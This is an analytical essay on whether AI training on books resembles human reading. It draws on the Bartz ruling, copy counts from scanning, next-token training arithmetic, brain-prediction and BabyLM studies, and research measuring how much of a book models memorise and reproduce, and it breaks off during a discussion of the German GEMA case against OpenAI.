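US law forbids people to break the digital locks on films and other works, but users may obtain an exemption if the ban is likely to hinder their non-infringing uses over the next three years (Federal Register, 2012). The head of the U.S. Copyright Office recommends exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress decides. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* included a proposed exemption for "space shifting" films from DVDs, because people who had bought a DVD wanted to watch it on devices with no disc drive, such as tablets.

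Maria Pallante, then head of the Office, recommended against it. According to Next TV's *No Fair Use Carve-Out for Tablet-Friendly DVD Copies*, she was not convinced the copies would be lawful, and wrote that the law does not guarantee users a work in their "preferred format". She also thought home copying might harm the developing market for films online. The Librarian agreed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, replied that personal space shifting is fair use and that the decision ignored reality.

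The refusal has limited force as a precedent because it came from an administrative process in which the people asking for an exemption had to make the case for it, and because a paperback has no digital lock to break. It is still relevant because the DVD owners were ordinary people who wanted copies only for their own use. If their copying is legally doubtful, Anthropic gains little in court by showing that it did what a reader with a scanner does. The comparison is more useful as a moral argument, because few people think that a person who scans their own paperback has wronged its author.

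*Texaco* is another reason not to base the whole argument on whether copies were distributed. The company lost even though its photocopies stayed with its own scientists. These are the main cases side by side.

| Case | What the copier started from | Who used the copies | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax (1984) | Free television broadcasts | The people who taped them | Yes |
| *Texaco* (1992) | Three subscriptions | Individual scientists inside the company | No |
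| MP3.com (2000) | CDs bought in bulk | Subscribers who owned the same CD, or bought it | No |
| Google Books (2015) | Books borrowed from libraries | The public, for searching and snippets | Yes |
| *ReDigi* (2018) | Songs bought by the sellers | The next buyer | No |
| Internet Archive (2024) | Books bought or donated | The public, for reading in full | No |
| Bartz, scanned library (2025) | Books bought in bulk, then destroyed | The company's staff | Yes |

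The copiers who lost their cases either supplied whole works to other people or made extra copies for reading. The Bartz scans avoid both only if the company can show that it turned each book into a single file.

### Counting the copies of one paperback

In the running example, the company buys one copy of the novel. The count below assumes that nobody makes a backup, the contractor keeps nothing, and the company deletes no earlier version of the file.

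| Stage | Paper | Files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company buys the paperback | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A contractor scans it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The contractor throws away the pages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineers make a working copy for a training set | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| They make a cleaned version, without page numbers and headers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| They turn the cleaned text into tokens | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Scanning leaves no extra copy once the paper pages are thrown away. But engineers then make a working copy while keeping the library copy, which adds one. The training process then copies the tokens repeatedly, and the weights may also retain some of the text.

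Alsup's scanning holding only allows the company to keep searchable digital copies of its books. For the working copy and every later copy used to turn the novel into training material, he relied on his more contested holding that training is a transformative use.

Like the company's scan, the novelist's leaves one copy where there was one before. The novelist can then read it ten times, learn from it and write a book without making another copy, apart from whatever the tablet briefly holds in memory. The company, by contrast, has to copy the file again before its model can learn anything.

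Like Texaco, the company has now made several internal copies from one purchase, but it uses them differently. Texaco's scientists read their copies, as the journal's publisher intended subscribers to do, while no engineer needs to read the tokenised novel.

A company could keep fewer copies by deleting the library file once it had made a clean tokenised version. One digital copy would again replace one printed copy between training runs. Anthropic chose to keep everything, and it valued the library as a resource apart from training.

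### Small changes to the facts

Alsup tied his holding closely to what Anthropic did, and fairly ordinary changes would weaken it.

If the company keeps the paper, it has two copies for the price of one and cannot say that the file replaced the paper. Alsup's holding might still apply, since he noted that the number of copies rose by at least one in *Texaco*, Google Books and the Betamax case, and he treated all three as support. Resale would be harder to defend. If the company scans the paperback without damaging it, sells it for $5 and keeps the file, two owners have copies from one purchase. The first sale rule covers the sale of the paper, but Alsup's reasoning depends on the buyer's right to a permanent copy, which the company gives up when it sells the book. A student who scans a textbook and then sells it is in the same position, and that conduct is questionable too.

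The format-shifting argument doesn't cover a scanning contractor that keeps the scans, because those files don't replace books the contractor bought. Anthropic's contractors may have made copies of their own, but Alsup didn't decide the matter because neither side had raised it.

If five AI companies pool their money to buy one paperback and each receive the scan, only one of the five files can replace the paperback. Alsup relied repeatedly on the fact that Anthropic had not shown, shared or sold its files outside the company. Sending a file to another company and deleting the original would not help either, because ReDigi did that with songs and lost. The *ReDigi* court did suggest that people could lawfully sell a cheap memory stick with their purchased songs on it, since the object itself changes hands. A company might try to sell its disks on the same theory, but it would first have to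 show that its scans were lawful copies.

The last variant is a borrowed book, which is what Google scanned. A borrower may read the novel until the due date but has no right to a permanent copy, so the argument from replacement doesn't apply. Google won instead because it made each copy for a specific fair use such as search, and because both it and the libraries took great care to secure the files. Alsup, by contrast, found no internal limits on access to Anthropic's pirated library copies. A company that trained on borrowed books would have to defend its scans entirely by what it used them for.

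### Whether other courts have followed the holding

No court appears to have adopted or rejected the format-shifting holding since June 2025. Anthropic settled the case before an appeals court could review the ruling. Lawyers most often compare it with Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which concerned books that Meta had downloaded rather than scanned. According to *Training on Trial* (2026), Chhabria did not treat the unlawful source of the copies as decisive, so he did not need to consider what buying the books would have permitted.

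The holding therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other judges may follow or ignore. The next case may depend heavily on where the authors file it. A California court could adopt Alsup's reasoning. A trial judge in New York would have to start from the Second Circuit's statement that digitising a book is not transformative, and the company would need to show that keeping the file to itself makes the copying fair anyway. Authors could also bring the derivative work claim that the *Bartz* plaintiffs chose not to make.

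## Learning: what happens to a book in a model and in a reader's mind

The company in the running example now has the novel as a file but has not yet trained a model on it. In the Bartz order, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic did next with its own scans. Engineers first chose which books to use, checking each book's language, its subject and whether its author was famous, sometimes by opening the file. They combined their selections with other text into "data mixes" and compared the results of using more books, fewer books or different ones.

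Anthropic then made a working copy, a cleaned copy and a tokenised copy of each chosen book, and could drop duplicates during the cleaning. To make the tokenised copy, software replaced each short sequence of characters with a number from a dictionary that Anthropic had compiled. Anthropic copied this version repeatedly during training. The authors argued that each finished model also retained "compressed" versions of the books, which were a fourth kind of copy. Alsup assumed this for the purpose of his ruling, without deciding how much of a book's wording a model keeps.

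Developers copy the text so many times because each experiment with a new mix of training data needs its own copies, a large training run spreads the text over many machines, and some runs go through the same text more than once. A passage held in a chip's memory for a fraction of a second may not last long enough to count as a copy under US law, unlike the files on disk.

### One training step in numbers

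Training teaches a model to predict the next token. In an example from *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, a model might give a high probability to "never" after "Better late than". Nobody has to label or explain the text, because the right answer is always the token that comes next in the book.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early LLM. The aim was to maximise the log probability of each token, given up to 1,024 tokens before it. Engineers usually put a minus sign in front and call the result the loss, which training then reduces:

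L = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The sum is over all the tokens in a passage, and the logarithms are natural. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability.

Suppose the novel contains the sentence "The narrator had been lying", and the model has processed everything up to "been". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that it has only four words to choose from. The model computes a score z for each word and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

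p(word) = e^z(word) ÷ the sum of e^z over all the words

It gives "lying" a probability of 0.20, so the loss at this point is −log 0.20, or 1.61.

The training program then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each number. To lower the loss, the program should raise the right word's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lower every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. A setting called the learning rate, here about 0.26, scales all these changes.

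| Next word | Probability before | Push on its score, before scaling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying (the author's word) | 0.20 | up 0.80 | 0.25 |
| asleep | 0.40 | down 0.40 | 0.37 |
| honest | 0.30 | down 0.30 | 0.28 |
| away | 0.10 | down 0.10 | 0.10 |

The loss for the same word is now −log 0.25, or 1.39. In a real model the scores depend on billions of weights, and the program can change them only by changing the weights. It traces the gradient back through the model and adjusts each one:

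new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

A real update usually changes any one prediction by much less than this, and it covers many passages at once. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-2 model trained on 524,288 tokens per update. If the novel is 130,000 tokens long, it would fill about a quarter of one update. The model's window is 1,024 tokens, so the novel would be split into about 127 passages, and the model could never process the chapter with the lie together with the chapter that exposes it. Current models can process much longer passages.

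After the update, the program keeps the changed weights and discards the probabilities, the gradient and its temporary copy of the passage. Many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients until the run ends. No weight belongs to the novel alone, because every other passage changes the same weights, sometimes in the opposite direction. The tokenised file stays on the company's disk until somebody deletes it, but the model does not use it when it later generates text.

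The update makes the author's exact word more likely and "asleep" less likely, even though "asleep" might have made an equally good sentence. In that respect training aims at expression rather than ideas, although copyright does not protect a single word. What the weights store is still mostly general, because very many passages push the model towards grammatical English and conventional narration, while few push it towards this author's particular sentence, unless the book appears in the data many times. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* that researchers treat low loss as a sign of both good performance and memorisation.

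### The same novel in a reader's head

An adult reading silently at an ordinary speed, about 240 words a minute, finishes the novel in about seven hours. The reader's eyes rest on most words for roughly a quarter of a second, skip many of the short ones and sometimes jump back. A practised reader recognises each word without effort.

Psychologists who study reading call the negative log probability of a word its surprisal, which is the amount the word adds to a model's loss. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) uses the known link between surprisal and reading time: people tend to take longer to read words with higher surprisal. This is evidence that readers have expectations about what comes next, but it doesn't show how they form them. Hosseini and colleagues found that even untrained models predicted reading times well above chance, and concluded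 that the match probably had little to do with how the models represented the text.

A person can recognise every word on a page and still not follow the story. The psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk distinguished three things a reader forms: a record of the wording, a set of the statements in the text, and a situation model, which is a mental model of the people, places and events described. Forming a situation model requires knowledge that the text does not supply. For example, if a narrator claims never to have met a host, but an earlier chapter put them both at the same small dinner, the reader infers that the narrator is lying, though the author never says so.

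In 1988 Kintsch proposed that readers understand text in two steps. Each word first calls up many associations, including irrelevant ones, so "bank" may bring to mind both money and rivers. Associations that fit each other and the context then strengthen one another, and the rest fade.

A 1972 experiment by the psychologist John Bransford and two colleagues illustrates the situation model. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath the log, which describes the same scene in different words. When the turtles sat beside the log, the two sentences described different scenes, and people could tell them apart more easily. According to later brain research, following a story means linking events across sentences and updating the context as the story goes on (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026,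 *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*).

The aspiring novelist therefore finishes the book remembering the plot, some characters and perhaps an idea of how the author hid the lie, but much less of the wording. A model's training loss does not favor learning the scene over learning the wording. The model may still have to keep track of the scene, because the words after "the murderer was" are hard to predict without information about who did what.

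A person understands a book and learns from it at the same time. In an LLM, the two usually happen separately. If a customer pastes a novel into a chatbot and asks why the narrator lied, the model processes the text and answers, but its weights don't change. The weights do change during training, when nobody is asking about the plot. The authors sued over training, although answering the customer's question looks more like reading.

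### Do brains predict the next word too?

Neuroscientists have compared people and language models directly, and some of their results seem to support the analogy between training a model and human learning. Goldstein and colleagues asked 50 people to go through the transcript of a half-hour podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the ten words before it. The guesses were right 28 per cent of the time, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6 per cent of the time. The words people predicted well tended to be the ones GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79), and people's top guess matched GPT-2's for about half the words.

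The researchers then played the podcast to nine people with epilepsy while electrodes recorded activity directly from their brains. They did not ask these listeners to guess anything. They represented each word as a list of numbers and used a regression to estimate the brain signal from it. The estimates were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began the word. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains, like LLMs, constantly predict the next word, although they did not think the internal mechanisms were the same.

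Other studies compare brain activity with activity inside a model. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, gave 43 models the same sentences people had read or heard during brain recordings. They fitted a regression to predict the recordings from each model's activity and tested it on held-back sentences. The best model, a version of GPT-2, reached close to 100 per cent of what any model could explain in two sets of recordings and 32 per cent in the third. These percentages allow for noise in the recordings, so in one of the first two sets, 100 per cent meant a correlation of only 0.32 with the recorded signal. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, which was not true of any other language task.

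Some later work points the same way. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that larger models with more context match the brain more closely in both the content and the order of their processing. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers tuned models to match brain recordings less well and concluded that the match is crucial for strong language performance.

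The most influential results have not held up well. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The original analysis shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and a predictor based only on which scans were close in time outperformed GPT-2. When Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage within a single set, sentence length and position in the passage fully explained how well an untrained model did. Those two features and the meanings of individual words, without context, explained most of the trained model's score.

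Hadidi, Feghhi and Song found similar problems across a wider range of models and recordings, but noted that many studies in the field avoid them. According to *Open reviews* (2025), the problems affect only results from "a particular thread of papers".

The evidence that the brain predicts a word before it begins has a different weakness. In natural speech, a word carries information about the words before it, so a regression can use it to estimate earlier brain activity even if the brain predicted nothing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by replacing the brain recordings with things that cannot predict, including the sound of the speech. The same supposed signs of prediction appeared, and those in the sound remained after the usual statistical corrections.

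Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, examined what the early signal contained. If a listener's brain activates a word in advance, the pattern before the word should resemble the pattern after it. In about ten hours of recorded listening and the podcast data from Goldstein and colleagues, they found the early signal again, but it had almost no stable overlap with the later pattern. They did find clear traces of words listeners had already heard.

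Yang and colleagues compared language models with brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Models predicted brain activity reliably in all three languages, but models that took account of context did not consistently predict it better than fixed lists of word meanings, and the order of a model's layers did not match the brain's hierarchy. The similarity between models and brains seems to come largely from the fact that both represent what words mean.

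People clearly can predict words, and predictable words are easier to read. But it is much less certain than it seemed in 2022 that their brains learn or process language by the method that trains an LLM. These experiments also compared how people and models process language and did not measure how a book changes either. Goldstein and colleagues gave their listeners a questionnaire after the podcast, but only to check that they had understood it. Even a perfect match in processing would not show whether a novel changes a reader the way training on it changes a model.

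### The amount of text each needs

Children are exposed to 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million in ten years, according to estimates collected by Hosseini and colleagues. (Another estimate they cite is only about 20 million.) Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). That is more than 100,000 times what a child hears by the age of ten. A person reading day and night at 240 words a minute would need around 90,000 years to read it all.

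The novel's 100,000 words are about a thousandth of the language that a 13-year-old may have encountered, but less than a hundred-millionth of Llama 3's training text.

Since 2023, researchers have run an annual contest, the BabyLM Challenge, to find out how much a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers supply text that includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles. In 2025 they also capped repetition at the equivalent of ten passes through the data, because they considered dozens or hundreds of repeated exposures unrealistic for a child.

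Entrants submitted 32 models that year. Charpentier and colleagues report that some scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. All of them scored lower than people on GLUE, which includes questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A prize-winning study at the accompanying workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation.

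Results from the 2026 contest show the same split between grammar and knowledge. The best new model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), trained within the 100-million-word limit, scored 78 per cent on the grammar test BLiMP, where guessing would score 50. It scored 55 per cent on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would also score 50. On a test of tracking which objects were in which box, which requires about the simplest situation model there is, it scored 22 per cent, compared with 20 for guessing.

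*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also announced a new track in this year's contest for English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that beat the baseline by 11 points and was in first place when it was submitted. Edman and Fraser had an LLM summarise and translate the organisers' English text, then trained their model on the result. The improvement is real, but it relied on an LLM that had itself trained on far more text than any child hears.

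Hosseini and colleagues, however, found that a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words matched brain recordings almost as well as models trained on much more, which suggests that huge quantities of text may not be necessary for everything. But they followed the methods of Schrimpf and colleagues and used the same recordings, so the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues casts doubt on this result too.

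Models train on far more text than any person reads, which shows that they learn differently, but this difference alone gives neither side a strong argument about what is owed for a book. A company can point out that one novel hardly matters among trillions of tokens, and an author can answer that the company needed nearly everybody's books, which no reader does. But a person who learns slowly and has to read 50 novels where somebody else needs five does not owe more for each novel. The amount of text affects what anyone owes only indirectly, for example through the number of copies made or the effect on sales.

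### Experience, goals and the choice of what to read

Word counts leave out most of what a child learns from. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) stresses that people acquire language through several senses and by interacting with others, while LLMs learn from text. The aspiring novelist has told lies and been caught, and uses that experience to understand the narrator. A model's weights start as random numbers, so everything it can connect with the narrator's lie comes from its training data, which for some current models includes pictures and sound.

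So far BabyLM has not shown that adding pictures or conversation closes the gap in efficiency. In 2024 no entry for text with images beat the organisers' own models, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than them. Models that learned from a larger model's feedback generally scored below those that trained on text alone. The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied held entrants back, and captioned pictures also leave out much of what a child experiences.

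A reader's purpose also affects what they read and how closely. The aspiring novelist may pick this paperback for its unreliable narrator, skim the descriptions and read the last chapter three times. A model doesn't choose the books it trains on, and the training program applies the same loss function to the climax and the copyright page, unless data cleaning has removed that page.

According to the Bartz order, Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write accurately and compellingly. It could have trained without any books, but would then have had to spend more on alternatives such as hiring staff writers to produce examples of good prose. The company therefore chooses the books for a purpose and the model changes as a result, whereas a human reader both chooses the book and is changed by it.

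That division makes it harder to say who the reader is, but it doesn't by itself make the comparison wrong. Schoolchildren don't choose the books they are assigned, and many read them only to pass an exam, yet they are as free to read as anyone else. Choice and purpose matter only if the freedom to read exists to protect people who have purposes of their own.

### Whether it is learning, and whether that makes it free

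It is easy to confuse the claim that models learn, in a proper sense of the word, with the claim that they do the kind of learning that makes a person free to read a book.

There is good evidence that models learn, if "learning" means a lasting change through experience that improves how something deals with new cases. People say that a dog has learned a command without supposing that it learned as a child would. BabyLM includes tests with invented words, such as choosing a past tense for the verb "veed", which a model cannot answer by looking up a stored sentence. Charpentier and colleagues found that scores on this test did not change for roughly the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. They suggest that the models may have been moving from memorisation or overgeneralisation to true generalisation. None of this requires a brain-like mechanism, so the comparison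 with human learning depends little on the brain studies.

The second claim does not follow from the first, as human cases show. Chickering, a Texaco scientist, photocopied journal articles for his files and learned from them, but Texaco still lost the copyright case, so learning does not excuse every copy. A traveller who buys a thriller and remembers nothing of it owes the author no more than an attentive reader does, so the freedom to read a book does not depend on learning from it.

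Someone can therefore accept that models learn and still believe the company owes something more. The Authors Guild's complaints about stored copies and a saturated market fit this position, because both could be true even if a model learned exactly as people do.

The details of training best support the comparison with human learning if people can read without permission because they take a book's ideas and leave its expression. Training rewards a model for predicting the exact wording, but what the model accumulates may be mostly grammar, facts and technique, which nobody owns. Whether it also retains the wording is a question about memorization.

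Wei and colleagues take a middle position. They ask whether a particular decision in training substantially increased what the model memorised, and don't treat the word "learning" as a defence for the copying. Their example is Pythia, whose makers used an openly available collection that repeated some high-quality sources, so that Wikipedia appeared up to three times. A company that repeated the novel 50 times would have to justify that choice, even if its model learned just as much about storytelling as one trained on the book once.

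On this approach, whether a model learns fairly depends on what its developer did. But the approach mainly addresses the concern about expression. A company that kept memorisation very low would still have made three complete copies of the novel to train its model, and the model could still compete with the author's next book.

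## Remembering: how much of a book's wording stays in a person and in a model

One defence of the comparison is that readers remember a book's ideas but forget its wording. Psychologists have tested this on people since the 1960s, and it is largely true.

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages, stopped the tape and asked whether a sentence was identical to one in the passage. One passage, about the telescope, described a man sending a letter to Galileo. Some listeners heard a test sentence that rearranged the words but kept the meaning, and others heard one in which Galileo sent the letter. When tested immediately, people noticed either change. After another 80 syllables, or about 27 seconds, they did little better than chance at noticing changes in wording, but they still caught most changes in meaning.

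Walter Kintsch and three colleagues followed the process for longer in 1990. After four days they could detect no memory of a text's wording, while memory of the situation it described had hardly faded. But Olga Gurevich, Matthew Johnson and Adele Goldberg reported in 2010 that people who heard a story once, without being told they would be tested, could tell its sentences from paraphrases better than chance, and some memory of the wording lasted six days.

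Repetition can help people remember a text's exact wording. In 1977 David Rubin asked students to write down familiar texts such as the 23rd Psalm and Hamlet's soliloquy. The students tended either to write a passage word for word or to leave it out, and seldom paraphrased.

Some people deliberately memorise far more. Actors learn whole parts, and the researchers Helga and Tony Noice found that they do this mostly by working out what a character wants, and less by rote. Many Muslims know the whole Quran, about 77,000 Arabic words, by heart. One American began learning Milton's *Paradise Lost* at 58 and nine years later recited all 10,565 lines over a weekend. When he was 74, John Seamon and colleagues tested him much as researchers test language models, by giving him two lines from the poem and asking for the next ten.

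### When a person's memory becomes a copy

Courts do not treat a person's memory of a text as a copy under section 101. A literal reading of the statute might include it, because a brain is a material object and can retain a poem learned at school for life. If courts read it that way, every child who learned a modern poem would need a defence, and judges could be asked to order the destruction of a memory as an infringing copy.

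A person needs no licence to know a text by heart, but copyright applies when they write it out or perform it in public. Someone who writes out a memorised poem makes a copy. An actor who speaks a memorised part in a theatre performs the play in public, and the theatre needs a licence for that.

People can also infringe without knowing it. In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Judge Richard Owen found the two melodies virtually identical. He did not believe Harrison had copied deliberately, but concluded that he had unconsciously reused a tune he had heard and forgotten. Owen held that this was still infringement, and an appeals court agreed in 1983. Harrison's access to the earlier song mattered because someone who arrives at the same melody independently does not infringe.

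People can also reproduce prose without realizing it. In 1891 the eleven-year-old Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote a story called "The Frost King". It closely followed a published tale by Margaret Canby, which someone had spelled into Keller's hand about three years earlier and which she did not remember. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy produced a milder version of this in the laboratory. Groups took turns naming examples of a category, such as sports, and each person later tried to add new ones. Someone else in the group had already given a few per cent of these supposedly new answers.

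So the law restricts what a person produces, not what they remember. If the same rule applied to models, a company whose model had memorised the $6 novel would not be liable for that until the model reproduced the text for somebody.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct the passage from the model by any means. Researchers usually show this by extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage. The weights are all that remains of the training text in the model, so a long and distinctive passage that comes out word for word must somehow have been in them.

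*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how models memorize books. Its expanded version covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). All the books came from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic also downloaded. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the others to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

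They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. At each step the model could choose only among its 40 likeliest tokens, a common setting. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Products like this shrink fast. A model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce the full 50 only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand. Even that threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per correct token.

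They then moved ten characters along the book and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 271,000 characters, gave about 27,000 overlapping tests. For each book they reported coverage, the share of its characters that fell inside at least one extracted continuation.

To check whether a fluent model could produce some of a book's sentences by luck, Cooper and colleagues ran their test on books the models should not have been able to memorise. They gave Llama models a novel published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability much above one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only passages it reproduced were ones found widely on the internet, such as verses from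 the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech.

### Famous books and ordinary ones

The results vary widely. The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Each column counts only continuations that the model would produce at least as often as the rate in its heading.

| Book and model | 1% of attempts | 10% of attempts | 50% of attempts |
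|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 (65 billion) | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia (12 billion) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books.

Coverage counts short pieces, and someone who needs 50 tokens of the book to get the next 50 must already have half of it. So Cooper and colleagues tried to recover *Harry Potter* in one go. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", searched for the most likely continuation, and kept feeding the output back in. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

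The same model had memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984* in short pieces and about half of *The Alchemist*. Models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba reproduced about 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token openings, and nearly 80 per cent when given 800-token openings (roughly 600 words).

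Most of the 200 books, however, were like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most, but its coverage of most books was still below 2 per cent, even at the one-in-a-thousand threshold. For the paperback in the running example, 2 per cent would be about 2,000 words, scattered in fragments and perhaps including the copyright page. Half the sample was not random and deliberately included bestsellers, so the share memorised of a typical book in Books3 is probably no higher. But the method undercounts, because the threshold is strict and longer openings revealed more of some books, though the gains levelled off.

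Average memorisation rates have confused both sides because they don't show whether a model has memorised a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, and defendants use figures like that to call memorisation a rare bug. But a model with that average can still recall nearly all of *1984*. Authors, in turn, cannot infer from a model's recall of *Harry Potter* that it contains their own books.

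In *Kadrey*, the judge found little proof that Meta's models reproduced the plaintiffs' text, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that compared the case with a German one. Cooper and colleagues' measurements mostly agree, since they found very little memorisation of nearly all the plaintiffs' books. But when given longer openings to continue, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, who was also a plaintiff. Because memorisation varies so much between books, Cooper and colleagues think class actions, in which many authors sue together over a common injury, are poorly suited to claims about it.

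Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models can also reproduce long stretches of some books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can make a model reproduce wording it would not otherwise output.

### Why a model can hold some books but not all of them

A rough calculation explains the pattern. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random bit strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could do well only by storing the strings. They then measured the point at which storage levelled off. Their models were far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so applying the figure to it is an extrapolation.

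70 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion training tokens = about 0.017 bits per token

A token of English averages around four characters, or 32 bits as plain text. A very good compression program might reduce that to about 3 bits, but the training text would still take up 45 trillion bits, about 180 times what the model can hold. So at least 99 per cent of the text cannot be stored word for word in the weights. The true share must be higher, because the weights also hold grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned.

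If every token got an equal share of the model's storage space, the novel's 130,000 tokens would get about 2,200 bits in total. That is enough for about 700 tokens of well-compressed text, or a couple of pages.

But training does not divide the model's capacity equally among texts, and a single book is small. At 3 bits a token, the whole novel takes 390,000 bits, the capacity of about 108,000 weights. This is only a measure of size, since no particular weights belong to the novel. The model has room for around 650,000 such novels if it stores nothing else, more than three times the number of books in Books3. The calculation rules out the claim that a model is a compressed copy of everything it trained on, but any given book could still be in it.

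Models memorise some books more than others mostly because the text of those books is repeated in the training data. A famous novel appears in several editions, in pirated files, on fan sites and in reviews. Cooper and colleagues found that models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online.

Repetition only partly explains how much of a book a model retains. Models of similar size that had apparently trained on the same whole book retained very different amounts of it, and newer Llama models retained more than older ones. Developers' choices, such as whether to remove duplicates, also affect retention, but nobody fully understands why a model stores one passage and not another.

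Rubin's students knew the psalm by heart because they had encountered it again and again, and many models have memorized *1984* for the same reason. But people do not memorize a 300-page novel word for word just by coming across it often. The man who learned *Paradise Lost* spent thousands of hours deliberately memorizing it. A model can memorize a whole book as a side effect of training for something else, and its developer may not find out until someone runs a test.

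### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

The law can ignore what a person remembers of a book and consider only what they produce. It is less clear that the law should do the same for a model, because the model's weights are a file that a company can sell, send abroad or let a million people download.

Section 101 counts an object as a copy even if people need a machine to reproduce the work from it. This seems to include a model that reproduces *Harry Potter* from a six-token prompt. A compressed music file also needs software to play it, and it counts as a copy. It also should not matter that no one can identify which weights store a given chapter.

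The better objection is that if a user must type in 600 words of *Beloved* to get the next 40, and do so again for every passage, much of the book is coming from the user. Also, a continuation that appears once in a thousand attempts is good scientific evidence of memorisation, but a user who receives a thousand different answers cannot tell which is the author's. On this view, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim* in a sense that matters to copyright, and a court would have to draw a line somewhere between them.

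Two European courts addressed the question within a week of each other in November 2025, and news reports often present them as opposites.

In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT produced the lyrics of well-known songs. On 11 November the Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models and could be extracted without deceptive prompting. It did not think it had to decide how memorisation works in detail. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, it made no difference to the court that the model stores a work as probability values rather than as a plain copy.

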